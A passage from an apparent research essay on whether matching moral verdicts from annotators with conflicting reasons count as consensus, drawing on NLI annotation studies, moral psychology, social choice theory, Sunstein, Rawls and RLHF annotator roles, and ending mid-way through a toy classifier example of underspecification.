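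The justice figure has nearly the opposite problem. "Deserved" and "not deserved" made up almost 90% of the annotators' choices, and someone who thinks an expectation is reasonable will usually say it is deserved. The ground largely repeats the verdict, so we can learn little about the annotators' reasons from the 0.727.

The study doesn't give a chance level for Jaccard overlap either. Harm accounted for 41.3% of the principles that annotators ticked for everyday morality, and respectfulness for 18.4%. If each annotator had ticked just one principle at random in those proportions, two annotators would have matched at least 22% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because annotators could tick several principles, but it suggests that chance accounts for a sizeable part of the 0.420 overlap.

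Above all, a low overlap shows that reasons differ, not that they are incompatible. In another item from the study, someone who is soon supposed to walk the dog says no because he walked it yesterday. The annotators all rejected this excuse as irrelevant. Several models also rejected it, but marked it as morally wrong. If those models had been applying a rule that an excuse fails only when it reports some wrongdoing, they should have accepted this one, since walking a dog isn't wrong. Only one model accepted it. Even on this item, where choosing a different box from the annotators might have changed the models' verdicts, it usually didn't.

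### Within-label variation outside morality

Researchers in natural language inference have looked more closely at cases where annotators choose the same label for different reasons. Their data don't involve moral judgments, but their methods are better developed, and their studies also show how much the results depend on the methods used.

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* found within-label variation, where annotators gave different reasons for the same label, in 16 of 122 items (13%). The researchers counted two explanations as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. The items weren't typical, since 110 of them were picked because only two or three of five earlier annotators had agreed on a label. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted explanations from e-SNLI into eight kinds of reasoning and found more than one kind on 613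 of 1,002 items (61%). The two rates probably differ largely because the papers used different criteria for what counts as a different reason, and because e-SNLI's annotators were explaining labels they had been given.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* found, in both datasets it studied, that shared reasoning predicts a shared label better than a shared label predicts shared reasoning. It computed kappa for each pair of annotators twice, once on the kind of reasoning where their labels matched and once on the label where their kinds of reasoning matched. The paper's explanation is that people first reason and then choose a label, and that they diverge more in the reasoning. That may be right, but there were eight kinds of reasoning and only three labels, and some kinds nearly determine the label. For example, an annotator who says that the text doesn't mention something will usually answer "neutral".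 A similar asymmetry is likely whenever annotators choose from a long list of reasons and a short list of verdicts, including moral verdicts.

They also compared how much the annotators' kinds of reasoning overlapped across items. In the VariErr dataset, the overlap was 0.76 where all four annotators chose the same label and 0.56 where they split two against two. In LiveNLI, the figures were 0.62 and 0.60, so agreement on the label barely predicted agreement on the reasoning. Some of the variation came from annotators' habits. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of her explanations and another in 16%, though they had judged the same items. Moral annotators may have similar habits, in which case some of them will give a reason such as "it hurt her" for almost any item.

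*In the Eye of the Beholder* compares two judgments by the same person, the first based on a text and the second on an image. Among the pairs of explanations in which the label stayed the same and the reasons could be compared, the reason changed in 157, or about 40%. This shows that one person can reach the same answer for different reasons when the evidence changes, but it doesn't estimate how often two people do so on a single case.

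### Are stated reasons the operative ones?

All of these measures compare the reasons annotators state. If annotators make up their reasons after reaching a verdict, those who agree perfectly on reasons could still have reached the verdict in conflicting ways, and disagreement on reasons might not reflect any real difference. Language models also give reasons after the fact, which raises separate problems for testing them. Three lines of research on people are relevant to this problem in annotators.

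*Moral dumbfounding* means holding on to a moral verdict while being unable to give a reason for it. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described it in 2000 in an unpublished but very influential manuscript. They interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, adult siblings Julie and Mark have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. About 80% of the students said this was wrong. Many mentioned birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, students often dropped the reason but kept the verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it.

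Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this reading in 2015. They found that people tended not to believe the siblings' act was harmless, even though the story said it was. Someone who thinks the siblings are risking serious harm has a good reason to object. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or on a moral norm, they found hardly any dumbfounded people.

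Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that when people agree with a reason a researcher offers, this is weak evidence that they based their judgment on it. They looked for people who also mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it consistently to other cases. Few did all three, and dumbfounding reappeared. Likewise, in annotation, a ticked box shows that the annotator endorses a reason and free text shows that she can come up with it herself, but neither shows that she would apply it to other cases.

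In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser gave people pairs of scenarios that differed in one respect, and asked anyone who judged the two differently to justify the difference. This let them compare the principle that fitted a person's verdicts with the one the person stated. About 80% gave a justification that could explain their verdicts when the scenarios differed in whether the agent caused harm or allowed it, and about 60% did when they differed in whether the agent touched the victim. Only about a third did when they differed in whether the harm was a means to a goal or a side effect, although that distinction had affected their judgments. So people seem to be aware of some of the principles they use but not others.

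Even the justifications that looked adequate may have been slightly wrong. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues, including Cushman, tested versions of a dilemma in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by sending one man off a footbridge to his death. About a third of participants approved, whether the agent pushed the man by hand or with a pole. When the agent instead opened a trapdoor with a switch, about 60% approved. The agent's muscular force apparently mattered, not touch. A person who explains her verdict by saying that the agent touched the victim may therefore be naming something that usually accompanies the real cause.

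In an experiment published in 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a paper form. As participants turned the page, a hidden slip of paper came away and exposed reversed versions of two statements. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Some 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said.

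This shows that people can produce a fluent moral argument for a view they didn't express. It is weaker evidence that they invent their reasons for views they do hold. The reversal often depended on a word or two, so some participants may have assumed they had misread the statement the first time. Others may have gone along with the form to avoid an awkward conversation. The participants were also responding to general statements in a survey, whereas an annotator who explains her verdict on Case 1 still has the case in front of her.

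Stated reasons still have some use. In Cushman, Young and Hauser's study, most people could explain two of the three distinctions they relied on. But when two annotators give the same reason, or different ones, a researcher should treat this as a prediction about what they will say next and check it.

### Asking about an incongruent case

A researcher can check this by giving the same annotators an incongruent case. Suppose 100 annotators all judge Case 1 "wrong", but 60 say the school hurt Mia and 40 say it treated the pupils unequally. The researcher then gives them all the incongruent Case 2, where only Mia gets a resit.

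| Reason given for Case 1 | Case 2: permissible | Case 2: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The school hurt Mia (60) | 45 | 15 |
| The school treated pupils unequally (40) | 8 | 32 |

In this invented example, a panel that agreed unanimously about Case 1 splits 53 to 47 on Case 2. Their stated reasons predicted the split fairly well, since 75% of the first group found Case 2 permissible and only 20% of the second did. But 23 people gave a verdict that didn't fit their stated reason. Some may have held a more complicated principle than they wrote down, such as a view of fairness that takes need into account. Others may have written a reason that had little to do with their judgment.

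This method can reveal a split even if the annotators' stated reasons are inaccurate. If people who agreed on Case 1 settle on opposite verdicts on Case 2, they are following rules that are incompatible over a range that includes both cases. The stated reasons help researchers find Case 2 and interpret the result, but researchers can count the verdicts without trusting those reasons.

The researcher needs to rule out carelessness. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer annotation questions without a settled view and form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention. They examined two datasets of the kind that developers use to train models on human ratings. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. She should therefore repeat Case 1 some days later.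 If 5% of annotators change their verdict on the repeat, a few percent dissenting on Case 2 means very little, but a 53 to 47 split is far too large for such changes to explain.

Repetition can't replace the incongruent case, however. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Similarly, the care and fairness annotators could judge Case 1 repeatedly and agree every time, even though their reasons differ.

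The order of the cases may matter too. An annotator who has just written that unequal treatment is wrong may feel bound to say the same about Case 2, which would make her stated reason look more predictive than it is. The researcher can give half the annotators Case 2 first, or ask for explanations only after collecting all the verdicts. She should also use several incongruent cases that differ in their details, since annotators might disagree about Case 2 because of something specific to exams.

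All this takes extra work, but probably less than collecting detailed reasons for every item. Kumar and Jurgens gave each annotator 30 dilemmas when asking only for a choice of action, and seven when asking for the full set of answers. At that rate, an annotator could judge a case and three variations of it in less time than she would need to give the full set of answers for one case.

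## Whether such a label should count as consensus

Suppose 100 annotators all judge Case 1 "wrong" but split 53 to 47 on Case 2. A researcher who knows this still has to decide how to store Case 1. The verdicts on it are a consensus if the word means only that they match. People usually also expect a consensus to give others a reason to accept the verdict, and developers a reason to build it into a model. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars disagree about whether agreement can do this when the reasons behind it conflict.

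### Unanimity without shared reasons

Economists often assume the *Pareto principle*, under which society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that this ignores people's reasons. He calls a unanimous preference that rests on differing reasons *spurious unanimity*, and argues that it has no normative force, meaning that it doesn't commit anyone else to agreeing.

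His argument concerns an observer, such as a policy-maker, who has to rank the options on society's behalf and needs reasons for the ranking. People's preference for an option isn't a sufficient reason, because they may be expressing a mere taste or may have overlooked some consequences. The observer can't add reasons of his own, since the point of the Pareto principle is to derive society's ranking from its members. That leaves the members' reasons, and when these conflict, the observer has no way to choose between them. He may still agree with the unanimous preference, but only by adopting one side's reasons.

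Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life, expect the neighbour's businesses to take little interest in them, and want the bridge for the small convenience it will bring. Mongin thinks the international organization that will pay for the bridge shouldn't treat this unanimous support as a case for building it.

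Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, points out that people might insist on a unanimous choice even when they know how differently they arrived at it, so discounting that choice may seem high-handed. But the bridge can't both sweep away the old way of life and leave it intact, so one of the groups will be disappointed. Mongin doesn't call either group irrational. Each could defend its preference, and the problem arises only when an observer tries to rely on both defences at once.

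### Alice and Bob

Metschl adapts a numerical example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob must choose between two options, *x* and *y*, without knowing which of two situations, *s*₁ or *s*₂, they are in. They disagree about how likely each situation is and about how good each outcome would be.

| | Alice | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of *s*₁ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
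| Probability of *s*₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Value of *x* in *s*₁ | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Value of *x* in *s*₂ | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Value of *y* in *s*₁ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Value of *y* in *s*₂ | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected value of *x* | 4.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Expected value of *y* | 5.0 | 6.9 | 4.45 |

An option's expected value is the sum of its values in each situation, each multiplied by the probability of that situation. For Alice, *x* is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 and *y* is worth 5.0, so she prefers *y*. Bob also prefers *y*, by a wider margin. But if we average Alice's and Bob's probabilities, average their values, and calculate expected values from those averages, *x* is worth 6.0 and *y* is worth 4.45.

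*x* has the higher average in both situations. If *y* is chosen over *x*, Alice loses nine points and Bob gains seven in *s*₁, while Alice gains three and Bob loses seven in *s*₂. They agree on *y* only because each expects the situation in which they gain from it.

Averaging assumes that a point on Alice's scale is worth the same as a point on Bob's, which is debatable. But the difficulty also arises for other rules. Metschl describes a theorem about rules that combine people's probabilities and values into group probabilities and values. According to the theorem, if people's probabilities and values differ enough, any such rule that always respects unanimous preferences has to copy one person's probabilities or one person's values.

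Several theorists have therefore tried to narrow the Pareto principle. Isaac Levi proposed counting a unanimous preference only if everyone would keep it after adopting anyone else's probabilities. Alice and Bob's preference for *y* fails this test because each would switch to *x* after adopting the other's probabilities. Alice would then value *x* at 7.9 and *y* at 2.5, and Bob would value *x* at 7.6 and *y* at 3.4. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler instead apply the principle only where people already share the relevant probabilities. According to *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014), this restriction makes it possible again to combine people's preferences without a dictator, at least when everyone has precise probabilities.

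### From preferences to moral verdicts

Annotators can agree on a verdict in the way Alice and Bob agree on *y*. Suppose a school moves Mia to a less demanding class. One annotator thinks she will be happier there but learn less, and cares most about learning. Another thinks she will learn just as much but be less happy because she will miss her friends, and cares most about happiness. Both answer "wrong", but if they swapped their beliefs about what will happen, both would answer "permissible". This label would be a poor basis for any claim about what the school should do, because it depends on at least one annotator being mistaken about the facts.

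A researcher can often prevent this by writing the facts into the case. If the case states that Mia will be happier but learn less, the two annotators will disagree openly. This is roughly the remedy of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. It works as long as annotators believe the stated facts, but the students who doubted that the siblings' act was harmless apparently did not.

The care and fairness annotators agree about the facts of Case 1, however, so the closest parallel is Mongin's version of the bridge example in which nothing is uncertain. Everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want the old way of life gone but regret that the poor will be better off, because the poor will then demand more say in politics. The sentimentalists want to help the poor but regret the loss of the old way of life. Each group thinks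 the effect it wants outweighs the one it regrets, so both support the bridge. Mongin concludes that an observer still has to decide which effect is the benefit, and that the unanimous preference doesn't help with that decision.

The cynics count the comfort of the poor against the bridge and the sentimentalists count it in favour, but in Case 1 the fairness annotator doesn't count Mia's hurt in the school's favour, and nor does the care annotator count the unequal treatment in its favour. An observer can therefore condemn the school on both counts. Mongin might reply that the observer is using a principle neither annotator holds, on which both hurt and unequal treatment matter. That is true, but the observer doesn't need this principle to reach the verdict, because either annotator's principle is enough. He would need it for Case 2, where he has to choose between them.

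Mongin's objection is therefore much stronger against treating "wrong" on Case 1 as a precedent for Case 2 than against the label on Case 1 itself. His further point, that preferences alone aren't reasons, is easier to accept when applied to verdicts than to preferences. If Alice and Bob are choosing their own holiday, it matters that they want *y*, because they will have to live with the choice. The annotators don't attend Mia's school, so their verdicts matter only if they have some insight into the case or some standing to decide it.

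The theorem about combining probabilities and values does not directly apply to verdicts, which contain neither. There is also no agreed way to divide up the reasons behind a verdict, and Mongin acknowledges that whether unanimity is spurious depends on how reasons are divided. In his model a reason is either a probability or a value, but a researcher could describe the annotators' reasons on Case 1 as different ("it hurt Mia" and "it was unequal") or, more broadly, as the shared view that the school mistreated Mia. Asking both annotators about Case 2 avoids this problem because their answers don't depend on how anyone words the reasons.

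### A majority for the verdict and against every ground

Disagreement about reasons can also make a group contradict itself. For example, three annotators might judge whether a teacher was wrong to read Mia's exam mark aloud to the class. All three think it was wrong if it harmed her or was unfair to her, and permissible otherwise.

| | Did it harm her? | Was it unfair? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
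| Annotator A | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Annotator B | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Annotator C | No | No | Permissible |
| Majority | No | No | Wrong |

Two of the three annotators say "wrong", but two of the three also deny that the act was harmful, and two deny that it was unfair. If the researcher takes a majority vote on the verdict, she stores "wrong", but if she takes a vote on each ground and then applies the rule they all accept, she stores "permissible". This is a version of the *discursive dilemma*, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986 for panels of judges.

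Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, shows that majority votes on the reasons for a verdict can contradict the verdict even when it is unanimous. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which he does only if he had a duty of care, acted negligently and caused the harm. Each judge thinks a different condition is missing, so all three would deny damages. Yet two judges support each condition, so a panel that votes condition by condition would award them. In the moral equivalent, one annotator finds only harm, another only unfairness and the third only a breach of trust. All three call the act wrong, but two of the three reject each ground.

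A different voting threshold can remove the conflict. If an act is wrong whenever at least one of three grounds applies, and everyone on the panel calls it wrong, then at least a third of the panel must support the same ground. A researcher could therefore accept any ground with that much support. But on a panel of three, a single annotator who saw harm could then condemn an act that the other two found blameless. More complicated rules have no such remedy. For example, Nehring proves that if an act is wrong only when at least two of four grounds apply, any method of voting separately on the grounds will sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict, unless one person decides everything.

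The example assumes that annotators answer yes or no to each ground, but most forms only ask them to tick the ones that apply. An empty box next to "unfair" may mean that the annotator considered unfairness and rejected it, or that she ticked "harm" and stopped. Ticks alone can't show that a panel contradicts itself. The annotators in the example also share a rule for getting from grounds to a verdict. The care and fairness annotators don't, and if asked to vote on grounds, they would first disagree about which ones to list.

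### Investors and trustees

Nehring doesn't think either the verdict or the grounds should always prevail. He distinguishes *shared self-interest*, where the people deciding bear the consequences themselves, from *shared responsibility*, where they decide on behalf of someone else.

Suppose two people can put money into a project that pays back ten times the investment if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. They want to invest only if the chance of success is above 10%. One thinks the first event is 90% likely and the second 10% likely, and the other thinks the reverse. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and votes against. But if they average their estimates, they get 50% for each event, which makes the chance of success 25% and the project an excellent investment.

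If two people are deciding whether to invest their own money, Nehring thinks they should follow their unanimous verdict. Each knows what the other thinks and still expects to lose money, so overruling them would be paternalistic. People are entitled to make their own mistakes, and two people can disagree without either being irrational. He also sees no need for a group to justify a decision that none of its members contests.

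Now suppose the two are trustees managing a child's money. Their own wishes no longer count, only their judgments about the two events. Since the events are independent, the trustees' conclusions add no information to those judgments, so the group can reasonably invest even though both members would vote against it. Nehring admits that this is odd, because a single trustee who put the chance of success at 9% would be right to refuse.

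Annotators of a moral dataset are usually closer to the trustees. They will not be affected by what a chatbot tells Mia's teachers, and the pupils who will be affected have no vote. Members of an online forum who label posts to train their own moderation tool are one exception. It hardly matters that some of them find a kind of post cruel and others find it dull if they all want it removed.

This doesn't justify overturning a unanimous "wrong" whenever the panel rejects every ground. Nehring's argument is strongest when the judgments about the grounds contain all the relevant information, as in the investment example, but judgments about moral grounds probably leave some out. People in Cushman, Young and Hauser's study often couldn't state a distinction that had affected their verdicts, so an annotator's "wrong" may reflect something that no box on the form would have captured. If all three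 annotators condemn the teacher and no ground has a majority, the researcher has reason to ask them more questions before storing either answer.

### Agreeing on the case and leaving the theory open

Judges face a similar problem and often deal with it by explaining their decisions narrowly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*: people agree on the outcome of a case and on a narrow explanation of it, but not on fundamental principles. As Caputo explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Sunstein thinks that agreement on general theories is close to impossible in a society with many moral outlooks, and that people can accept an outcome even if they would have reached it by different reasoning.

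Sunstein also thinks that convictions about particular cases should take priority over general principles. He cites *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilize people against their will. In his view, Justice Holmes went wrong by reasoning from a very general principle of public welfare without testing it against narrower ones. This is a serious answer to Mongin, whose observer has only the annotators' reasons as evidence. If Sunstein is right, people can be more certain that the school wronged Mia than of any theory about why, so their disagreement about the theory is a weak reason to doubt the verdict.

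However, matching verdicts aren't enough for an incompletely theorized agreement, because Sunstein's judges also share a narrow explanation. The annotators of Case 1 might both accept that a school shouldn't leave a struggling pupil out of an offer it makes to everyone else. This explanation covers Case 1 and similar cases but leaves Case 2 open. A researcher could write such an explanation, ask both annotators whether they accept it, and store it with the label. A shared explanation would be much harder to find for the school that moves Mia to a less demanding class, because the annotators disagree about what the move will do to her.

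The usual objection is that agreement on one case doesn't settle how to decide the next. Sunstein's judges decide the next case by analogy, but any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so a judge needs some view about which similarities matter. Sunstein accepts that judges can't get this view from analogy alone, and in later work he concedes that they need some theory. The care and fairness annotators would probably disagree about how similar Case 2 is to Case 1, and their agreement on Case 1 doesn't show which of them is right.

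Courts can accept judges agreeing on an outcome for incompatible reasons because they have ways to limit what a decision commits them to. A judge publishes reasons, a later court can explain why a new case is different, and a legislature can pass a law that overrides the courts' reading. A bare label in a dataset has no written opinion that anyone could narrow later, so stating its limits explicitly is more important than it is for a judgment.

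Caputo applies Sunstein's idea to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Some alignment researchers build collections of decided cases for a model to reason from. They start with a few cases, ask experts which features matter, and have a language model generate variations. For a case about online safety, the variations might change the user's age. People then judge each version and may agree that a service should treat children differently from adults without agreeing on why.

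Caputo would let members of the public choose the principles instead of letting experts choose the features. A language model would generate cases to test those principles, and people who had chosen different principles would judge the same cases. Caputo would treat any answer they shared as an incompletely theorized agreement that the model could use. Unlike an ordinary majority label, it would come with a record of the different principles behind it. But Caputo also says nobody can fully predict how a model will extend a collection of cases to a new one, so a record of agreement doesn't determine what a model infers from it.

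### Rawls's overlapping consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls also defends agreement among people whose deepest reasons differ. In what he calls an *overlapping consensus*, people with different religious and philosophical outlooks endorse the same conception of political justice, each for reasons from their own outlook. A religious believer may support freedom of conscience because they believe faith has value only if it is freely held, and a follower of Kant may support it because they believe people should govern their own lives.

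Rawls's account does not support the label on Case 1, because it requires much more than matching verdicts. His citizens share principles that cover a whole range of political questions, and they can use those principles to argue about new cases. The believer and the Kantian disagree about why freedom of conscience matters, but they agree that the state must respect it. The care and fairness annotators share no such principle.

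Rawls also requires the agreement to be stable. He contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while neither is strong enough to win. His example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Each side tolerated the other when it had to and would have stopped if it had become dominant. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep supporting the shared principles even if their own group became dominant.

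A panel could come closer to Rawls's standard. Suppose the annotators agree that a school may make exceptions for pupils in difficulty, provided that it publishes the criteria and applies them to everyone. The care annotator accepts the rule because it lets the school help, and the fairness annotator accepts it because pupils with the same difficulties get the same treatment. Both would then have to apply it to Case 2, even if it gave a verdict they would otherwise have rejected. If the school had helped Mia without any published criteria, the care annotator would have to answer "wrong". If she did so even when most of the panel shared her view, that would be good evidence that she had accepted the rule. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, so this example only borrows his standard. But dataset builders who say they have found "shared values" are making roughly this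 kind of claim, and matching verdicts don't establish it.

### Convergence as evidence

One argument for counting such a label as consensus is that the annotators' reasons differ. If two people who start from different principles reach the same verdict, a mistake in one principle can't explain the agreement, whereas a mistake in a shared principle could.

Agreement can be much stronger evidence when the annotators' mistakes are independent. Suppose the care annotator and the fairness annotator are each right in 70% of cases, their mistakes are independent, and the researcher begins with no idea whether the act in Case 1 was wrong. When both say "wrong", the probability that they are right is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. If both annotators followed care and always gave the same answer, the second answer would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 70%.

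All this assumes that a moral verdict can be correct, which some philosophers deny. They could replace "correct" with something like "would survive careful reflection" and keep the arithmetic. A more practical difficulty is that the principles may not err independently. Two principles that were each right 70% of the time and erred independently would agree on only 58% of cases. In the earlier example, care and fairness agreed on 90% of a thousand school cases. If their mistakes were independent, each would have to be right about 95% of the time, so it is more likely that they share some mistakes. People who give different reasons may still have grown up with the same assumptions. In many past societies, for example, people with quite different religious and philosophical views agreed that slavery was permissible.

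Mongin gives an example in which an observer can tell that a judgment is wrong because it is unanimous. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's ball. The observer then asks each person whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer "odd", because the other person probably drew a black one, which would make the total one. If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white. The total is then two, so the observer should conclude that the number is even.

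Something similar can happen with a moral case if annotators notice different details. Suppose a café charges one customer twice the normal price and gives him twice the normal portion. An annotator who notices only the price says the café was unfair to him. One who notices only the portion says it was unfair to the other customers. Both answer "wrong", but their observations together show that the customer got what he paid for. This is probably rare, because annotators usually all read the same short text. Mongin's problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and think again. Annotators who discussed the café would also soon notice their mistake. But discussion makes their verdicts less independent, so a researcher should collect the verdicts before any discussion.

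Even at its best, convergence supports only the verdict on the case where it occurs. On Case 2, the care and fairness annotators disagree, so if each is right 70% of the time, their verdicts cancel out and leave the researcher with 50% confidence in either one. Two annotators who shared a principle would have given her only 70% confidence on Case 1, but they would also have given her 70% on Case 2. The care and fairness annotators' agreement on Case 1 might make her trust both principles a little more, but equally, so it can't help her choose between their verdicts on Case 2.

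### What the annotators are there to do

So far the annotators have appeared as trustees, judges and sources of evidence. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three roles for annotators and argues that developers often leave it unclear which one they intend. He is writing about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model using people's comparisons of its answers, but his distinctions also apply to a dataset of moral verdicts.

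In *extension*, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. The annotators should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them at will. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them.

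When annotations serve as *evidence*, annotators help the designers learn either a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a fact about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

Under *authority*, annotators decide what the system should do, and their decision counts because of who they are. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no such authority. A group might have it, as a kind of small legislature, if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the designers had agreed to be bound by its decisions.

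The significance of the 100 matching verdicts on Case 1 depends on the role.

| Role | What the agreement on Case 1 shows | What settles Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | How the designers would probably judge it | The designers' own verdict |
| Evidence about right and wrong | That the verdict is probably correct | Further evidence or argument |
| Evidence about a community | That nearly everyone there condemns the act | Nothing needs settling; the 53 to 47 split is the finding |
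| Authority | That the panel has decided the case | Another decision by the panel |

Conflicting reasons matter least when the label reports what a community thinks. If the 100 annotators are a fair sample, the label correctly reports that people there condemn what the school did in Case 1, just as a poll can be accurate even if people support the same party for opposite reasons. Conflicting reasons also matter little in extension, because the label's authority comes from the designers. Annotators who guess the designers' verdict for different reasons will sometimes guess differently, and the designers can correct them.

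When researchers treat annotators' verdicts as evidence about right and wrong, independent reasons strengthen the verdict on Case 1, while reasons that depend on contradictory beliefs, as with the less demanding class, undermine a verdict. Coyne mentions an argument, dating back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, that a majority of independent and fairly reliable judges is more reliable than any one of them. Coyne also notes that this doesn't always hold. A researcher who relies on this argument has to know how the annotators reached their verdicts.

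When a panel reaches the same verdict for incompatible reasons, the authority of that verdict, if any, covers only the case the panel judged. Spurious unanimity might seem most acceptable as a source of authority, since legislators often pass laws for conflicting reasons. Levi's example, which Metschl repeats, is a Catholic and a communist who both prefer a national health insurance plan that bans abortion to no plan at all. If both vote for it, nobody thinks the law is void. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that what citizens decide together should take effect, and he doubts that spurious unanimity is enough to overturn that idea. But a legislature votes on the text of a rule, which courts then apply to cases its members never discussed, whereas a panel that has only judged Case 1 has adopted no text that could be applied to other cases.

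Few existing datasets support even that claim. Crowd workers recruited and screened by a company are not a random sample of the public, and a company that discards workers who disagree with its own staff can no longer claim that the panel is independent. Coyne warns that a developer who presents such labels as the public's judgment may appear to pass on responsibility that it still holds.

Unclear instructions can also create conflicting reasons. If the only question on a form is whether an answer is harmful, one annotator may report what she thinks company policy requires, another what most people would think, and a third what she believes herself. All three may tick "harmful" even though they answered different questions. Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains why annotators often disagree in RLHF projects. It could just as easily lead them to agree on one case and then disagree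 on the next. At least this problem is easy to fix, because the researcher can state in the instructions whose judgment she wants.

### Three ways to store the label

A researcher can treat the label as a consensus on the case if she is reporting what a community thinks, if the annotators are standing in for the designers, or if the tool will never be used on a case that would divide the annotators. Sunstein's position also supports this, provided the annotators share a narrow explanation as well as the verdict. The researcher can record that everyone condemned the school without resolving the conflict between care and fairness.

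Because users may apply a general moral dataset to almost anything, it is better to mark the consensus as limited to the case. The arguments for and against the label differ least here, since Mongin's objection has little force against the verdict on Case 1 and the argument from convergence supports nothing beyond that verdict. The record might give the verdict on Case 1, the number of annotators who stated each reason, and the split on Case 2. A user who needed a rule about exceptions for individual pupils would then know that the panel hadn't agreed on one.

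The researcher should not call a label a consensus when the agreement depends on annotators' contradictory beliefs about the facts, as with Mia's move to a less demanding class, or when the annotators were answering different questions. She also should not claim consensus on a general rule that she inferred from the labels but never put to the annotators. She can still keep the vote counts, which are accurate, without calling them a consensus. A strict reading of Mongin would also deny consensus in Case 1, because the annotators' principles conflict. That seems too strong when both principles condemn the school and neither annotator sees the other's reason as a point in the school's favour.

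For many older datasets, there is no way to choose among these options because nobody recorded the annotators' reasons or asked them about an incongruent case. The datasets' builders could still describe the labels more exactly, as verdicts that most annotators shared for unknown reasons. They could also ask a new panel to judge incongruent versions of the most widely used cases.

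## What a model learns from the verdicts alone

A developer who finetunes a language model on a moral dataset usually has only the cases and their verdicts. Suppose the care and fairness annotators agreed on every verdict. If a teacher then asks the model about Case 2, where only Mia gets a resit, it will still give an answer, but no label in the training data specifies what that answer should be.

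### Two principles with the same loss

The *cross-entropy loss* is the finetuning penalty averaged over all the training cases:

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ; θ).

Here *x*ᵢ is a training case, *y*ᵢ is its stored verdict, *N* is the number of cases, and θ stands for all of the model's internal numbers.

Two principles can both fit every label, so that *p*₁(*x*ᵢ) = *p*₂(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every training case. Suppose one model always gives 95% probability to the verdict of *p*₁, and another always gives 95% to the verdict of *p*₂. Both give the stored verdict 95% on every training case, so both have a loss of −log 0.95, or about 0.05. Adding more cases on which the principles agree changes neither loss. But if *p*₁ is care and *p*₂ is fairness, the first model gives "wrong" a probability of 5% on Case 2 and the second gives it 95%.

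The dataset would be identical if every annotator had reasoned from care and reached the same verdicts, so the model's answer on Case 2 can't depend on the annotators' reasons.

Labels that fit both care and fairness are an example of *underspecification*, where several rules fit the training data equally well but give different results on new cases.

Real moral datasets are often a little less ambiguous, because agreement filtering can keep some incongruent cases, labeled with the majority's verdict. On the filtered labels from the earlier pool, in which 80% followed care, a model with 95% confidence in its verdicts would have a loss of about 0.05 if it followed care and about 0.27 if it followed fairness.

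### A classifier with two inputs

A very small example shows what can determine which reason a model learns when the labels don't. The model takes two inputs for each case. The care signal is 1 if the school leaves a pupil in trouble without help and −1 if it helps. The fairness signal is 1 if the school treats the pupils unequally and −1 if it treats them alike. Case 1 is (1, 1), labelled "wrong". The only other training case, in which a school offers everyone a resit, including Mia, is (−1, −1), labelled "permissible".

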